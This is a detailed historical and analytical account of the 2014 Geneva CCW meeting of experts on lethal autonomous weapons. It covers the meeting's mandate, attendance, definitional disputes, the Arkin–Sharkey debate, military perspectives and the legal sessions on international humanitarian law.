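# The 2014 Geneva Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons

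## How the meeting came about, how it was run and who attended

The Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems was the first intergovernmental meeting devoted to weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. It ran from 13 to 16 May 2014 at the Palais des Nations, the United Nations' seat in Geneva, under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Diplomats from more than eighty countries attended, as did UN officials, the Red Cross, academics, military officers and campaigners. They did not negotiate or make any decisions. The chair, Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France, later reported on the discussion in his own name. Talks under the CCW have continued, and in 2026 an expert group on the same weapons adopted a final report on its latest three years of sessions (United Nations, 2026).

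*Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) is the fullest account of the four-day meeting. It summarises each session from notes that Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch and her colleagues took in the room. Wareham took part as coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the Campaign), a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that has sought a ban on fully autonomous weapons since 2013. Boulanin and Grip, who wrote from outside the Campaign, cover much of the same ground in *Humanitarian arms control*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and their account mostly matches hers.

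### The treaty and its consensus rule

The CCW dates from 1980 and deals with weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and its protocols contain the prohibitions and restrictions. The United Nations' *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2014) lists protocols on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. In May 2014 the treaty had 117 parties, according to UN News' *UN meeting targets 'killer robots'* (2014). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) pointed out that all five permanent members of the Security Council belong to the treaty.

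These parties, the High Contracting Parties, meet every year, usually in November, and decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. The rule helps keep the large military powers taking part, and it also lets each of them block any new protocol.

Supporters of a ban cite Protocol IV most often as a precedent. In that protocol, adopted in 1995, CCW states prohibited blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them on a battlefield. Delegates in Geneva disagreed about whether autonomous weapons resemble blinding lasers closely enough for the precedent to help.

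### From an NGO's report to a UN mandate

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which argued for a ban on autonomous weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), in *Informations générales*, credits that publication with first bringing the issue to international attention. This is slightly generous, since the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role in upholding the laws of war, had raised concerns in 2011 (ICRC, 2014). But the ICRC had asked states to think carefully before deploying such weapons, and the Campaign formed in spring 2013 around Human Rights Watch's demand for a ban.

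Christof Heyns brought the subject before governments. Heyns, a South African jurist, was then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert reporting to the Human Rights Council. In *Rapport du Rapporteur spécial sur les exécutions extrajudiciaires, sommaires ou arbitraires* (Heyns, 2013), he defined "lethal autonomous robots" as weapon systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. The CCW's term, lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), covers much the same idea, although the 2014 meeting did not agree on a definition. Heyns called for a moratorium. According to the Arms Control Association, NGOs then urged the CCW parties to convene a meeting.

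When Heyns presented his findings to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, twenty states responded. Several, including Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, wanted the CCW to take up the matter. The choice of forum mattered because the CCW needs consensus and deals with weapons in armed conflict, while the Council can vote and its remit includes killing by police in peacetime. A government wary of new law had some reason to prefer the CCW, but Pakistan wanted a ban and also asked for the CCW, so wariness cannot be the whole explanation.

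In October 2013, at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, sixteen states backed CCW talks. Simon-Michel proposed there that "an appropriate disarmament forum" take up the subject. He was due to chair the CCW's annual meeting the next month, where states would decide on the proposal. On 14 November, the day before the decision, Wareham (2013) stated the Campaign's support for the proposed mandate in *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Annual Meeting of States Parties*, speaking for 44 NGOs in 22 countries. Nobody objected the next day, though the outcome had not been certain. NGOs had described China as hesitant, but China's delegate disputed this in Geneva six months later, saying that his country had "vigorously contributed" to the decision.

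### What the mandate allowed

Under the mandate of 15 November 2013, the chairperson was to convene a four-day informal meeting of experts on questions raised by "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", with discussion limited to the CCW's aims. He was then to submit a report to the parties' meeting in November 2014, "under his own responsibility" and "objectively reflecting the discussions held".

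Delegates had authority to discuss but not to negotiate. They could argue for a ban, a moratorium or no new law at all, but they could not start drafting a protocol. The meeting was not a Group of Governmental Experts, the more formal body through which the CCW had handled landmines, explosive remnants of war and cluster munitions, and which can adopt recommendations by consensus. Wareham (2015) notes in *Report on Activities* that the UN translates the key documents of such a group into its official languages, which makes it easier for developing countries to take part. The mandate for the third informal meeting, in April 2016, which UNODA reproduces, allowed the experts to agree on recommendations by consensus, a power they did not have in 2014.

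Simon-Michel was personally responsible for the report, so he did not need any delegation's approval for the text. This left him free to record a pre-emptive ban among the options that speakers had raised. It also meant that the report committed no government to anything, and a government that disliked part of it could attribute that part to the chair.

The words "emerging technologies" also affected the meeting's scope. The United Kingdom told the meeting that it understood the discussions to exclude existing systems and remotely operated ones, and the United States also set aside remotely operated drones, so the meeting avoided a dispute over drone strikes.

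### The Red Cross meeting of March 2014

Governments, universities and research institutes organised at least six preparatory meetings between December 2013 and March 2014. Officers from Australia, Canada, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States discussed the law at the US Naval War College. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, held a conference, and Japan, Turkey and Poland hosted a round table in New York.

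The most substantial of these was an ICRC meeting in Geneva from 26 to 28 March, attended by 13 independent experts and 21 states, including China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The ICRC published its summary on 9 May, four days before the CCW meeting opened, and presented the highlights there on the first day.

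For its own meeting the ICRC defined autonomous weapon systems as weapons that can independently select and attack targets. It tied autonomy to what it named the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking a target. A weapon may steer itself, in other words, without being autonomous in the sense that worried the ICRC. Speakers in March also used a US Defense Department scheme that later debate has largely kept:

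- A human is "in the loop" when the weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, as with some homing munitions.
- A human is "on the loop" when the weapon selects and attacks by itself but an operator can step in and stop it. Defences against incoming rockets work this way.
- A human is "out of the loop" when the weapon needs no further human action after activation. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a radar to attack, fall into this class.

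Some weapons with autonomy in their critical functions were therefore already in service, mostly in simple surroundings and against objects. Systems able to make complex decisions and adapt to their environment did not exist. One speaker in March said that a weapon that could select and attack targets with full autonomy was already feasible, if its user would accept a high rate of failures and accidents.

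Participants differed widely on policy. Some thought existing law was sufficient, while others wanted an explicit ban or a legal rule requiring "meaningful human control". The British NGO Article 36 coined that phrase for the human role that it says must remain in each individual attack. Participants recognised that human control over selecting and attacking targets was important, but were less clear about what would make it meaningful. Only the United States and the United Kingdom had published national policies, so most governments would arrive in May without a settled position.

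### Four days in Geneva

In the CCW (2014) programme, each theme had a session chair. Simon-Michel chaired the military session himself and asked four ambassadors to lead the others as "friends of the chair", a CCW term for diplomats who run a session on the chair's behalf and summarise it at the end.

| Time | Session | In the chair | Main questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May, morning | General debate | Simon-Michel, France | National positions |
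| 13 May, afternoon | Technical issues, part 1 | Michael Biontino, Germany | Autonomy, automation and predictability |
| 14 May, 10.00–11.30 | Technical issues, part 2 | Michael Biontino, Germany | Existing systems and the next steps in robotics |
| 14 May, 11.30–13.00 | Ethics and sociology | Pedro Motta Pinto Coelho, Brazil | Social acceptance; humans and robots |
| 14 May, afternoon | Law, part 1 | Aya Thiam Diallo, Mali | International humanitarian law |
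| 15 May, morning | Law, part 2 | Yvette Stevens, Sierra Leone | Responsibility, human rights, the right to use force |
| 15 May, afternoon | Operational and military aspects | Simon-Michel, France | Military uses and limits; effects on stability |
| 16 May, morning | Wrap-up | Simon-Michel, France | Session summaries and national statements |
| 16 May, afternoon | Concluding session | Simon-Michel, France | The chair's draft report |

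The programme allotted six hours to law and an hour and a half to ethics, although the ethics discussion resumed after lunch. Several terms were central to the legal sessions. International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians. Under the Martens Clause, people whom no specific rule covers remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. A weapons review is the legal check that states must carry out on new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. The NGO Article 36 is named after this provision.

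Invited experts opened each thematic session with short talks, and then states, the ICRC and NGOs spoke. The general debate overran, so the first technical session began at about four o'clock instead of three. Comments on the law ran over from Wednesday into Thursday morning. Wareham, who was used to CCW meetings that started late and took long breaks, noted that this one used every available minute until Friday afternoon, when it closed an hour early.

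Michael Møller, acting director-general of the UN Office at Geneva, which hosted the meeting, gave the most pointed speech of the opening. He complained that international law too often responds only after atrocities have happened, and urged delegates to take "pre-emptive action" and keep the decision to end life under human control. He had no vote, and the states that did were not bound by his appeal. Wareham's reading of the speech as a call for a ban is fair. The text in UN Geneva's *Acting Director-General of UNOG Urges CCW Meeting to Take Bold Action* does not contain the word "ban", but it holds up Protocol IV, which is a ban, as "an example to be followed again". Møller also thanked the Campaign by name.

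### Who came

Official releases, including UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014), report record attendance but give no number. According to Wareham, the UN unit that services the CCW put the total at 87 countries. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations confront killer robots challenge* (2014) gave the same figure on the closing day, but its breakdown of 71 parties and signatories plus 12 observers adds up to 83. In September, Wareham counted 86 governments (74 parties and signatories and 12 observers) but gave 87 elsewhere in the same document.

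The most likely explanation for the May discrepancy is a late correction. On the last afternoon, Simon-Michel added four countries to the list of participants in his draft report, which would account for the difference between 83 and 87. The Campaign probably combined the final total with a breakdown from the uncorrected list. The final total still differs from the September count by one country.

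More than forty of the 117 parties did not attend. Wareham adds that two dozen further countries registered but did not appear. The turnout was still high by CCW standards, and in November the United States expressed satisfaction with it in the *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2014).

Thirty countries made opening statements, though France sent its statement by email because time had run out. China and Israel did not speak in the general debate but did later in the week. The Czech Republic, Guatemala, Mali and Norway addressed the subject publicly for the first time, bringing the number of states that had done so to 48. Wareham concluded that few governments had yet developed a policy.

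The Campaign, by contrast, came prepared, with 40 registered delegates from 12 member organisations, its own nameplate in the hall and a daily side event that drew more than a hundred people each time. Two of its delegates, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Peter Asaro, were also among the experts invited to address the plenary. Boulanin and Grip record that other NGOs, including the Quakers and the World Council of Churches, came independently.

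All 18 expert speakers were men. The provisional programme lists 17, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2014) includes the eighteenth, Youngwoon Park of South Korea's Agency for Defence Development. No woman spoke from the podium until Diallo took the chair on the second afternoon. Norway's delegation raised the matter in the general debate, as did Jody Williams, the Nobel peace laureate who had led the campaign against landmines. Heyns, the only expert from an African institution, called for more women and more people from the Global South to take part.

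The complaint had some effect. Women in the Campaign's delegation met on 14 May to plan a response. Supporters published lists of women with relevant expertise, and Article 36 began collecting the names of men who pledged to refuse seats on all-male disarmament panels. In July, the NGO's *Presentation to the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2014) cited Security Council Resolution 1325, on women, peace and security, to argue against excluding women from such talks. At the second CCW meeting, in April 2015, ten of the 30 invited speakers were women, by Wareham's count, and only the opening technical panel was all male.

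## What autonomy means and what armed forces would use it for

Raja Chatila, a roboticist at France's national research centre (CNRS), opened the technical session by dividing autonomy into four capacities: collecting data through sensors, interpreting the data, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. In Wareham's summary, he defined an autonomous weapon as one that can "decide and act without the assistance of another agent". He called autonomy a "relative notion" because each capacity can be simple or complex.

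Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, has all four capacities. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, quotes a US Navy description in which the gun searches for targets, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and then checks whether it has destroyed them. But Phalanx interprets little more than the speed and course of objects flying towards a ship, while a robot hunting fighters in a town would have to make sense of what people were doing. Chatila told delegates that machines would not achieve that kind of real-time understanding in the near future.

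Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked where the human operator belongs "in the loop". He had earlier led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 US policy, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He said people call a weapon autonomous because of how little control humans have over it, how complex it is or what task it performs. A weapon can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. An anti-tank mine, for example, is a very simple device, but nobody controls it once soldiers have laid it.

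Scharre also warned delegates against talking about machines as if they were people. He said machines respond to inputs and do not make "decisions", although Chatila had just listed decision-making among his four capacities. The US delegation agreed with Scharre, saying that humans set the criteria and the machine checks its inputs against them. The disagreement is partly about wording, since roboticists use "decide" for any selection between possible actions. But the American wording matters for responsibility, because it implies a human decision behind every attack, even if someone wrote the criteria long before.

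### The dispute over a definition

The programme asked speakers to distinguish autonomy from "automaticity". Delegates added "automated" as a third term and never settled how it differed from the other two. A speaker at the Red Cross meeting in March had offered a fairly clear distinction, which appears in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014). An automatic system follows fixed rules to do a set task. An autonomous one works out whether, when and how to act, relying on probabilities, so its behaviour is less certain. The speaker expected future weapons to combine the two.

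France thought it premature to write a definition of LAWS but named three features of autonomy: no human supervision, unpredictable action and the ability to adapt to a changing environment. It did not count existing automated or remotely controlled systems as LAWS. The United States found it "imprudent if not impossible" to define the term so early, and described autonomy as a spectrum with "no clean dividing lines". Boulanin and Grip report that Sweden also described a continuum and concluded that it was hard to say at what point a weapon becomes autonomous.

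Other delegations described the weapons by what they do or by how much control people keep. Norway's opening statement, *CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), treats highly automatic weapons already in use as a separate category, because tight limits on where and when they operate keep them under meaningful human control. Applying these descriptions to Phalanx helps show how far they differ.

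| Proposed by | What makes a weapon autonomous | Does Phalanx count? |
|---|---|---|
| France | It acts unsupervised and unpredictably, and adapts to change | No |
| Netherlands | Once activated, it selects and engages targets without human supervision or intervention | Not while the crew supervises it |
| Norway | It searches for, identifies and attacks targets with lethal force and without meaningful human control | No, given tight limits on its use |
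| ICRC | It independently selects and attacks targets | Yes |

France's three criteria covered no weapon in service in 2014. They might not cover many later ones either, because few commanders would want a weapon that acts unpredictably. An entirely predictable machine would fall outside the French description even if it killed people without supervision.

The ICRC and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) proposed that delegates look at weapons' critical functions instead of searching for a line between automated and autonomous weapons. UNIDIR hoped this would keep the discussion from depending on the technology of the day. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), its statement on the first morning, argued that weapons built with current technology could raise the same legal and ethical concerns as future ones. The ICRC suggested that states share their legal reviews of weapons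 already in use. This approach had a political drawback, since it brought existing systems back into talks that the United Kingdom and the United States understood to exclude them.

Austria's position on definitions is uncertain because the two main accounts of the meeting contradict each other. Wareham reports that the Austrian delegation called the need for common definitions "premature", while Boulanin and Grip write that Austria and Germany both wanted the meeting to produce a more substantive definition. Wareham quotes only one word, and Boulanin and Grip give no reference for their claim, although they cite Austria's opening statement elsewhere. Austria may have said that states would need a definition but could not write one yet, and each account may have reported only part of that.

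Delegates also argued over the word "lethal". France found it useful for separating attacks on people from attacks on objects. The ICRC replied that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and how vulnerable the victim is, so it is not a property of the weapon itself, and that so-called non-lethal weapons have killed people. The French distinction is also difficult to apply because a missile aimed at a vehicle usually kills whoever is inside.

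Some governments were impatient with the unsettled terminology. China's delegate said it was hard to review a weapon without knowing what one was reviewing, and Belarus pointed out that "man in the loop" was difficult even to translate into Russian. On the last day Ambassador Biontino, who had chaired the technical session, reported that the experts had found no "ready-made, generally accepted definition".

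### Civilian robots and military ones

The second technical panel covered robotics more broadly. Jean-Paul Laumond, also of the CNRS, surveyed humanoid robots. Hajime Wakuda of Japan's industry ministry discussed technology with both civilian and military uses, and Youngwoon Park described trends in military robots. Quentin Ladetto of the Swiss defence department said that autonomous weapons would depend on advances in many fields, most of which have uses far beyond the military. The sensors and software that help a car avoid pedestrians can also help a weapon find people.

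This makes research hard to prohibit, so the Czech Republic proposed banning particular operations instead. It could accept a ban on search-and-destroy missions with no human in the loop, but not on automatic defence against aircraft. The United States warned that an unscrupulous party could soon arm a robot vacuum cleaner in a garage. This supports the Czech worry about controlling research and suggests that autonomous weapons might spread well beyond the armies that first develop them.

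### Arkin and Sharkey

The first day ended with a debate between Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Noel Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield. They had been arguing about armed robots since at least 2010. Siegel (2014), in *Ron Arkin and Noel Sharkey debate lethal autonomous weapons at UN*, looked for a video and found none. The best guides to the debate are therefore Wareham's notes and each man's earlier papers on the subject.

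Arkin wrote that soldiers commit war crimes out of revenge for heavy losses, because of poor training or unclear orders, or under pressure to produce a high body count. He argued that a robot need not protect itself, so its designers could make it hold fire when a target is uncertain. It would feel no fear or anger. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress distort new information to fit what they already expect. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working beside soldiers might also discourage violations by recording them.

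In Geneva, Arkin called being human "the weakest point in the kill chain". He wanted robots to obey the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. If they could, he thought, there might be a moral duty to use them. He expected robots to reach that standard, "but not soon and not easily", and to do so in narrow situations in wars between states before counterinsurgency. His laboratory had tested its own prototype only in simulation. He backed a moratorium on deployment until research had shown whether robots could meet the standard, but he considered a ban premature and probably unenforceable, noting that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139.

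Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a founding member of the Campaign. He told delegates that decades of research had produced no reliable way for an autonomous weapon to tell civilians from combatants. In the paper he gave the ICRC in March, he explained that automatic target recognition worked on tanks in a desert or ships at sea but became unreliable in more cluttered surroundings, and that recognising a wounded or surrendering soldier was harder still. He argued that judging proportionality required an experienced commander, because no formula can weigh civilian lives against military advantage.

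Sharkey also expected enemies to adapt by learning to trick the weapons into striking the wrong targets and by building their own. Arkin had imagined one country using such machines in limited circumstances, but Sharkey thought they would spread widely and then meet other machines running unknown software, with unpredictable results.

Both men accepted that the machines of 2014 could not do what Arkin hoped for. They differed more deeply over what to compare a future robot with. Arkin compared it with a frightened soldier, while Sharkey compared it with a person and a computer working together, each doing what it does best. Like an autonomous weapon, a remotely operated one has no crew to protect and can carry the same sensors, so it offers several of the benefits Arkin described while leaving the decision to a human. Arkin's partial answer was that drone strikes had gone wrong with an operator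 directly in charge.

Sharkey proposed to rank weapons by human control over targeting instead of by autonomy. His March paper sets out five levels:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. The program lists targets and a human chooses among them.
3. The program selects a target and a human must approve the attack.
4. The program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto the attack.
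5. The program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey accepted the first two levels, given proper conditions for making the decision, and the third if the operator had enough time to think. He rejected the last two as too dangerous. The target and the setting also mattered to him. Phalanx and similar defences fit the fourth level quite well, but he thought they might be acceptable against military objects in predictable surroundings, with constant human monitoring. He brought the scheme back to the CCW in April 2018 in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018), which linked the levels to research on how people reason.

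The evidence on the two sides was uneven. Sharkey's account of target recognition described existing systems, and the robotics expert at the March meeting agreed that visual recognition was still unreliable. Sharkey's warning about how autonomous weapons would interact was an inference, since no two armies had fought each other with them. Arkin had ample historical evidence that soldiers break the law, but his case for robots rested on a simulation and a list of design possibilities. This was good reason to investigate the idea but much less reason to expect it to work. The ICRC has since stated that the technology for autonomous weapons exists and that both states and non-state groups can obtain it. That answers whether anyone could build them, but not whether they would spare civilians better than soldiers do, because a weapon can find and strike targets without being good at distinguishing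 civilians from combatants.

Jody Williams spoke first when Biontino opened the floor. She asked Arkin when the military-industrial complex had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties, and said that robots might be inevitable but giving them decisions over life and death was not. Arkin had pointed out in his essay that Human Rights Watch urged the use of precision-guided bombs in cities, but that argument concerns how to use a weapon, not why anyone built it. China's delegate, speaking personally, worried that "we're trying to design even more lethal ways of killing". Sierra Leone asked why Arkin was so optimistic about machines that take human life. Wareham notes that Arkin replied but does not record what he said.

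### The American directive

The US delegation described its own rules the next morning. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in November 2012, required designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Semi-autonomous weapons keep a human in the loop.

The delegation presented the directive mainly as a way to prevent failures and their unintended consequences. It mentioned rigorous testing and an "abort kill switch" that could make a weapon destroy itself or hold fire in unexpected conditions. It also said that people exercise judgement at many points, from development to the commander's decision to deploy a weapon in particular circumstances.

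Requiring "appropriate" levels of human judgement does not by itself mean that a person must approve every target. Sharkey's levels are defined by what a human does before each attack, but under the directive the right amount of judgement can vary with the weapon and its use, and some of it can come long before the attack. British policy at the time was stricter on its face because it ruled out the "autonomous release of weapons". Arkin still thought the directive restrictive enough to call it a "quasi-moratorium". On 25 January 2023, the Defense Department replaced the 2012 directive with a new version that keeps the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement.

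### What armed forces would gain

Four speakers with military experience opened the operational session on Thursday afternoon, each in a personal capacity. None made a strong case for buying the weapons.

Mark Hagerott of the US Naval Academy argued that warfare had moved from humans alone to humans working with machines, and was approaching a stage that machines would dominate. He expected short-term benefits and a long-term loss of human control, especially if armies released swarms of small devices. He proposed limits on the number of machines and on devices smaller than a human, and a ban on robots that impersonate people. Such rules would avoid the argument about autonomy, since an inspector can measure a machine more easily than its software, but they would leave large autonomous aircraft and ships mostly unrestricted. According to Boulanin and Grip, Hagerott also named practical risks,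 including cyberattack and the difficulty of operating alongside allied forces.

Heigo Sato of Takushoku University in Japan also thought the weapons would fundamentally change warfare. He was concerned that they would lack a human sense of the situation on the battlefield, and recommended "great caution". Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, was less alarmed. He expected armies to place autonomous weapons within the normal chain of command, under a responsible commander. He called them part of a revolution in military affairs but said they "don't generate new capability". He may have meant that they would do familiar jobs in a new way.

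Olivier Madiot, a lieutenant colonel in the French armed forces, was the most sceptical about their usefulness. He said that no one was planning to deploy such systems and that they would be expensive to buy and maintain. He thought their use "very unlikely" in populated areas where troops need contact with people to win their support. A speaker at the Red Cross meeting, however, had listed lower operating costs and smaller crews among the main attractions of autonomy. Neither speaker gave cost figures.

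The Czech Republic made the clearest case for the weapons. It expected them to reduce military losses and assumed that armies would deploy them for their "high efficiency" and lower failure rate, though its prediction of fewer failures was not based on any fielded weapon. Yet the day before, it had doubted that anyone would use a system with no human in the loop, because trust in machines has limits.

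The United States based its case more on existing equipment. Its delegation said that unmanned platforms could strike selected targets more accurately and cause less collateral damage, and that defensive systems protected soldiers and civilians from attacks that came with little warning. The second point is the better argument for autonomy, because a rocket can arrive before a person has time to respond, whereas a remotely operated drone may be accurate because a human is choosing its targets. Switzerland asked whether autonomy was the only way to counter such fast attacks. On the final day, the United States acknowledged the risk of using primitive sensors in cluttered surroundings. Sharkey had made a similar point earlier in the meeting.

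Pakistan responded to the claimed benefits by warning about how other states would react. It called the weapons "highly destabilizing" and predicted an "unchecked robotic arms race", in which states unable to match them might turn to nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. The better the weapons worked, the more reason a weaker state would have to look for a counter. In a policy brief later that year, Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler agreed that autonomous weapons could affect crises, particularly where a state feared that an enemy would try to blind it, but added that the effects could differ from one kind of weapon to another.

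### When the link fails

Scharre thought discussion of human control assumed an idealised world. By his count, 23 countries were developing armed drones, and programmers were already writing code for situations in which communications failed or events moved too fast for an operator. He asked whether an unmanned vehicle that loses its communications link should return home, strike fixed targets or switch to surveillance, and whether it could defend itself.

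Returning home is the most cautious choice. The vehicle has to navigate by itself, but it selects no targets. The military drawback is that an enemy that can jam the signal can end the mission, which gives an air force a reason to want a vehicle that can do more than return home.

A vehicle that has lost its link could continue its mission by striking fixed targets. If a commander chose a target such as a bridge or radar station before launch, the vehicle resembles a cruise missile and would count as semi-autonomous in American terms. But the commander's information becomes outdated during the flight. Civilians may have arrived since, and nobody can call off the attack. Switching to surveillance avoids that danger, though a vehicle that can't transmit has to store the data it collects until the link returns. If it also had permission to attack a mobile launcher it found, it would be selecting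 the target itself, at the fifth of Sharkey's levels.

Self-defence is probably the hardest of the four, though it looks more modest than the others. To fire back, the vehicle must identify a current or imminent attacker and then use force without human approval. A mistake could kill the crew of an aircraft that had only come close to look. The vehicle also has no crew to protect, and Arkin's case for robots had relied on their being able to hold fire when in doubt, even if that meant being destroyed. An owner might still want to protect costly equipment or keep it out of enemy hands.

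The example also shows a weakness in keeping a human "on the loop". The operator can stop the weapon remotely only while the communications link works. If the link fails during a mission, the weapon can continue without any human involvement unless its designers have programmed it to hold fire. Heather Roff of ICRAC reminded the meeting that communications often degrade in war. Designers would therefore have to plan for a lost link as an ordinary event.

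## Whether machines may kill: the ethical and legal sessions

The day before Scharre asked what a drone should do without its operator, delegates discussed whether a machine should ever kill without a person's decision. Ambassador Coelho of Brazil opened that session by calling Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics "fundamental". The laws come from Asimov's fiction, and the first forbids a robot to injure a human being. Taken literally, it would prohibit every weapon under discussion at the meeting.

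Dominique Lambert of the University of Namur in Belgium called robots "vital" for dirty, dangerous or boring work, Wareham reports. But he thought lethal weapons were different because they raised questions about the value of human life and the relationships that a peaceful world depends on. He wanted clear criteria for armed robots and a human in the loop whenever anyone used one.

Peter Asaro, the philosopher from ICRAC, argued that killing in war requires human judgement. The law of war permits killing under certain conditions, and someone has to judge whether those conditions hold. Asaro said that the Geneva Conventions presuppose human judgement, and that the law rests on recognising the people about to die as fellow humans. On this view, a machine cannot reason morally or consider what a life is worth, so it kills without the judgement the law requires, even when it hits the same target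 a careful soldier would choose. Asaro therefore called for a norm of meaningful human control over every use of violent force.

Improving the software would not overcome Asaro's argument, which makes it stronger than Sharkey's doubts about target recognition. But the same argument could apply to ordinary artillery crews, who fire at map coordinates without seeing the people they kill, let alone considering each of them. Asaro could reply that a commander has at least thought about who is likely to be there. That would save the argument, but the human recognition it requires would then amount to fairly little.

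Canada suggested that the "ugh factor" might vary between societies, and that people's fears could fade as civilian robots became common. It also asked about soldiers who grow attached to their bomb-disposal robots. Germany agreed that people come to accept what once shocked them, but it did not want society to get used to machines making life-and-death decisions before anyone had fully considered the ethics. Canada's observation is a good reason to distrust disgust as a guide, but it does little to weaken Asaro's claim, which was about what killing requires and not about how people feel.

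The United States delegation said that weapons are tools, and that humans decide when and where to deploy them and must do so ethically and legally. It then took up Arkin's question of how the ethical calculation changes if a weapon can reduce civilian casualties. This question is the harder challenge for Asaro, because insisting on human deliberation might mean accepting more civilian deaths. He can say that some ways of killing are wrong however many lives they save, but he then has to defend that view to the families of people who would have survived had a machine been used.

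### Three lawyers on existing law

Three lawyers opened the first legal session that afternoon, and all three thought existing law could deal with autonomous weapons. Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy said the weapons were not inherently illegal. Pakistan's delegation called this the panel's "unanimous view".

A weapon is unlawful in itself only if nobody could use it lawfully, for example because nobody can direct it at a military target. A rifle is not unlawful in itself, even though soldiers have murdered civilians with rifles. Nor would an autonomous weapon be, if its use could comply with the law in at least one realistic setting. The United Kingdom suggested a place with no civilians present, but added that such use would need a high level of human oversight.

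Melzer warned delegates not to get carried away by images from *The Terminator*. He said "any weapon can be used unlawfully" and that existing law was adequate. He saw great military potential in machines that would not commit the outrages that people commit out of emotion. This assumed that the machines would be good enough to replace soldiers where such outrages occur. He wanted governments to write guidance for weapons reviews and seek agreement on ethical limits.

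Matthew Waxman of Columbia University, a former official in the George W. Bush administration, went further and called a ban unnecessary and inappropriate. He disputed Asaro's premise that obeying the law of war inherently requires human judgement. He argued that autonomous weapons might reduce mistakes, so banning them in advance could have a moral cost. This argument requires only that such an improvement be possible, but a possibility is a weak basis for calling a ban inappropriate. Waxman also warned that a requirement of meaningful human control could cast doubt on many weapons already in service.

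Marco Sassòli of the University of Geneva, the most explicit speaker on the technology, said that computers could not yet tell civilians from combatants in targeting decisions, but that one could assume they would some day. He said they would process information faster than people and would not commit rape, and he argued that only human beings can be inhumane.

His support came with demanding conditions, however. Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, argued that a system would need constant updates on military advantage. A bridge may be a lawful target while enemy tanks depend on it, but not once the tanks have gone. A machine working from old information could apply the rule correctly and still destroy a bridge that was no longer a lawful target. He also wanted agreed measures for comparing machines with humans, a new account of which precautions are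 feasible, and clarity about the accountability of those who make and program the systems.

### Objections to the panel

The Red Cross observed that the lawyers had relied on "many assumptions and unknowns". It asked them to clarify whether "not inherently illegal" meant only "not illegal in all circumstances". The Red Cross was concerned with whether a given weapon could be used lawfully, which depended on testing. It did not see how anyone could adequately test or verify a weapon without being able to predict its likely effects.

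Sassòli had called predictability imperative, and France asked him what "predictable" meant. Heather Roff argued that autonomous systems behave probabilistically and are therefore unpredictable, which makes effective control impossible. But probabilistic behavior can still be predictable within limits, as when gunners know roughly how widely artillery shells will scatter. The Red Cross's version of the problem is more serious, because tests on a range can measure how a shell scatters but cannot reproduce everything a weapon might encounter in a town. Ambassador Diallo of Mali, who chaired the session, said in her summary that the weapons should be considered illegal if they proved unpredictable.

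Roff also answered the point about rape, saying that rape in war is often state policy, so replacing emotional soldiers would not remove its cause. A robot might still do whatever its owner programmed it to do. Belarus similarly feared that a state which regarded every adult in an enemy country as a potential soldier could program its weapons accordingly.

Pakistan rejected the comparison with ordinary weapons, calling an autonomous weapon "a killing machine" and saying it was "highly debatable" that the same legal principles could apply. Sweden objected more narrowly, saying that the law effectively ruled out using the weapons at this stage, although technology might change that. Belarus complained that if existing law were enough, one might as well disband the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing body for negotiating arms treaties.

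Bonnie Docherty gave the fullest legal reply in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2014). She said that where fighters mix with civilians, telling them apart means understanding people's intentions from clues such as tone of voice or body language, which a robot could miss or misread. She added that someone must weigh proportionality at the time of the attack, not just when a commander deploys the weapon.

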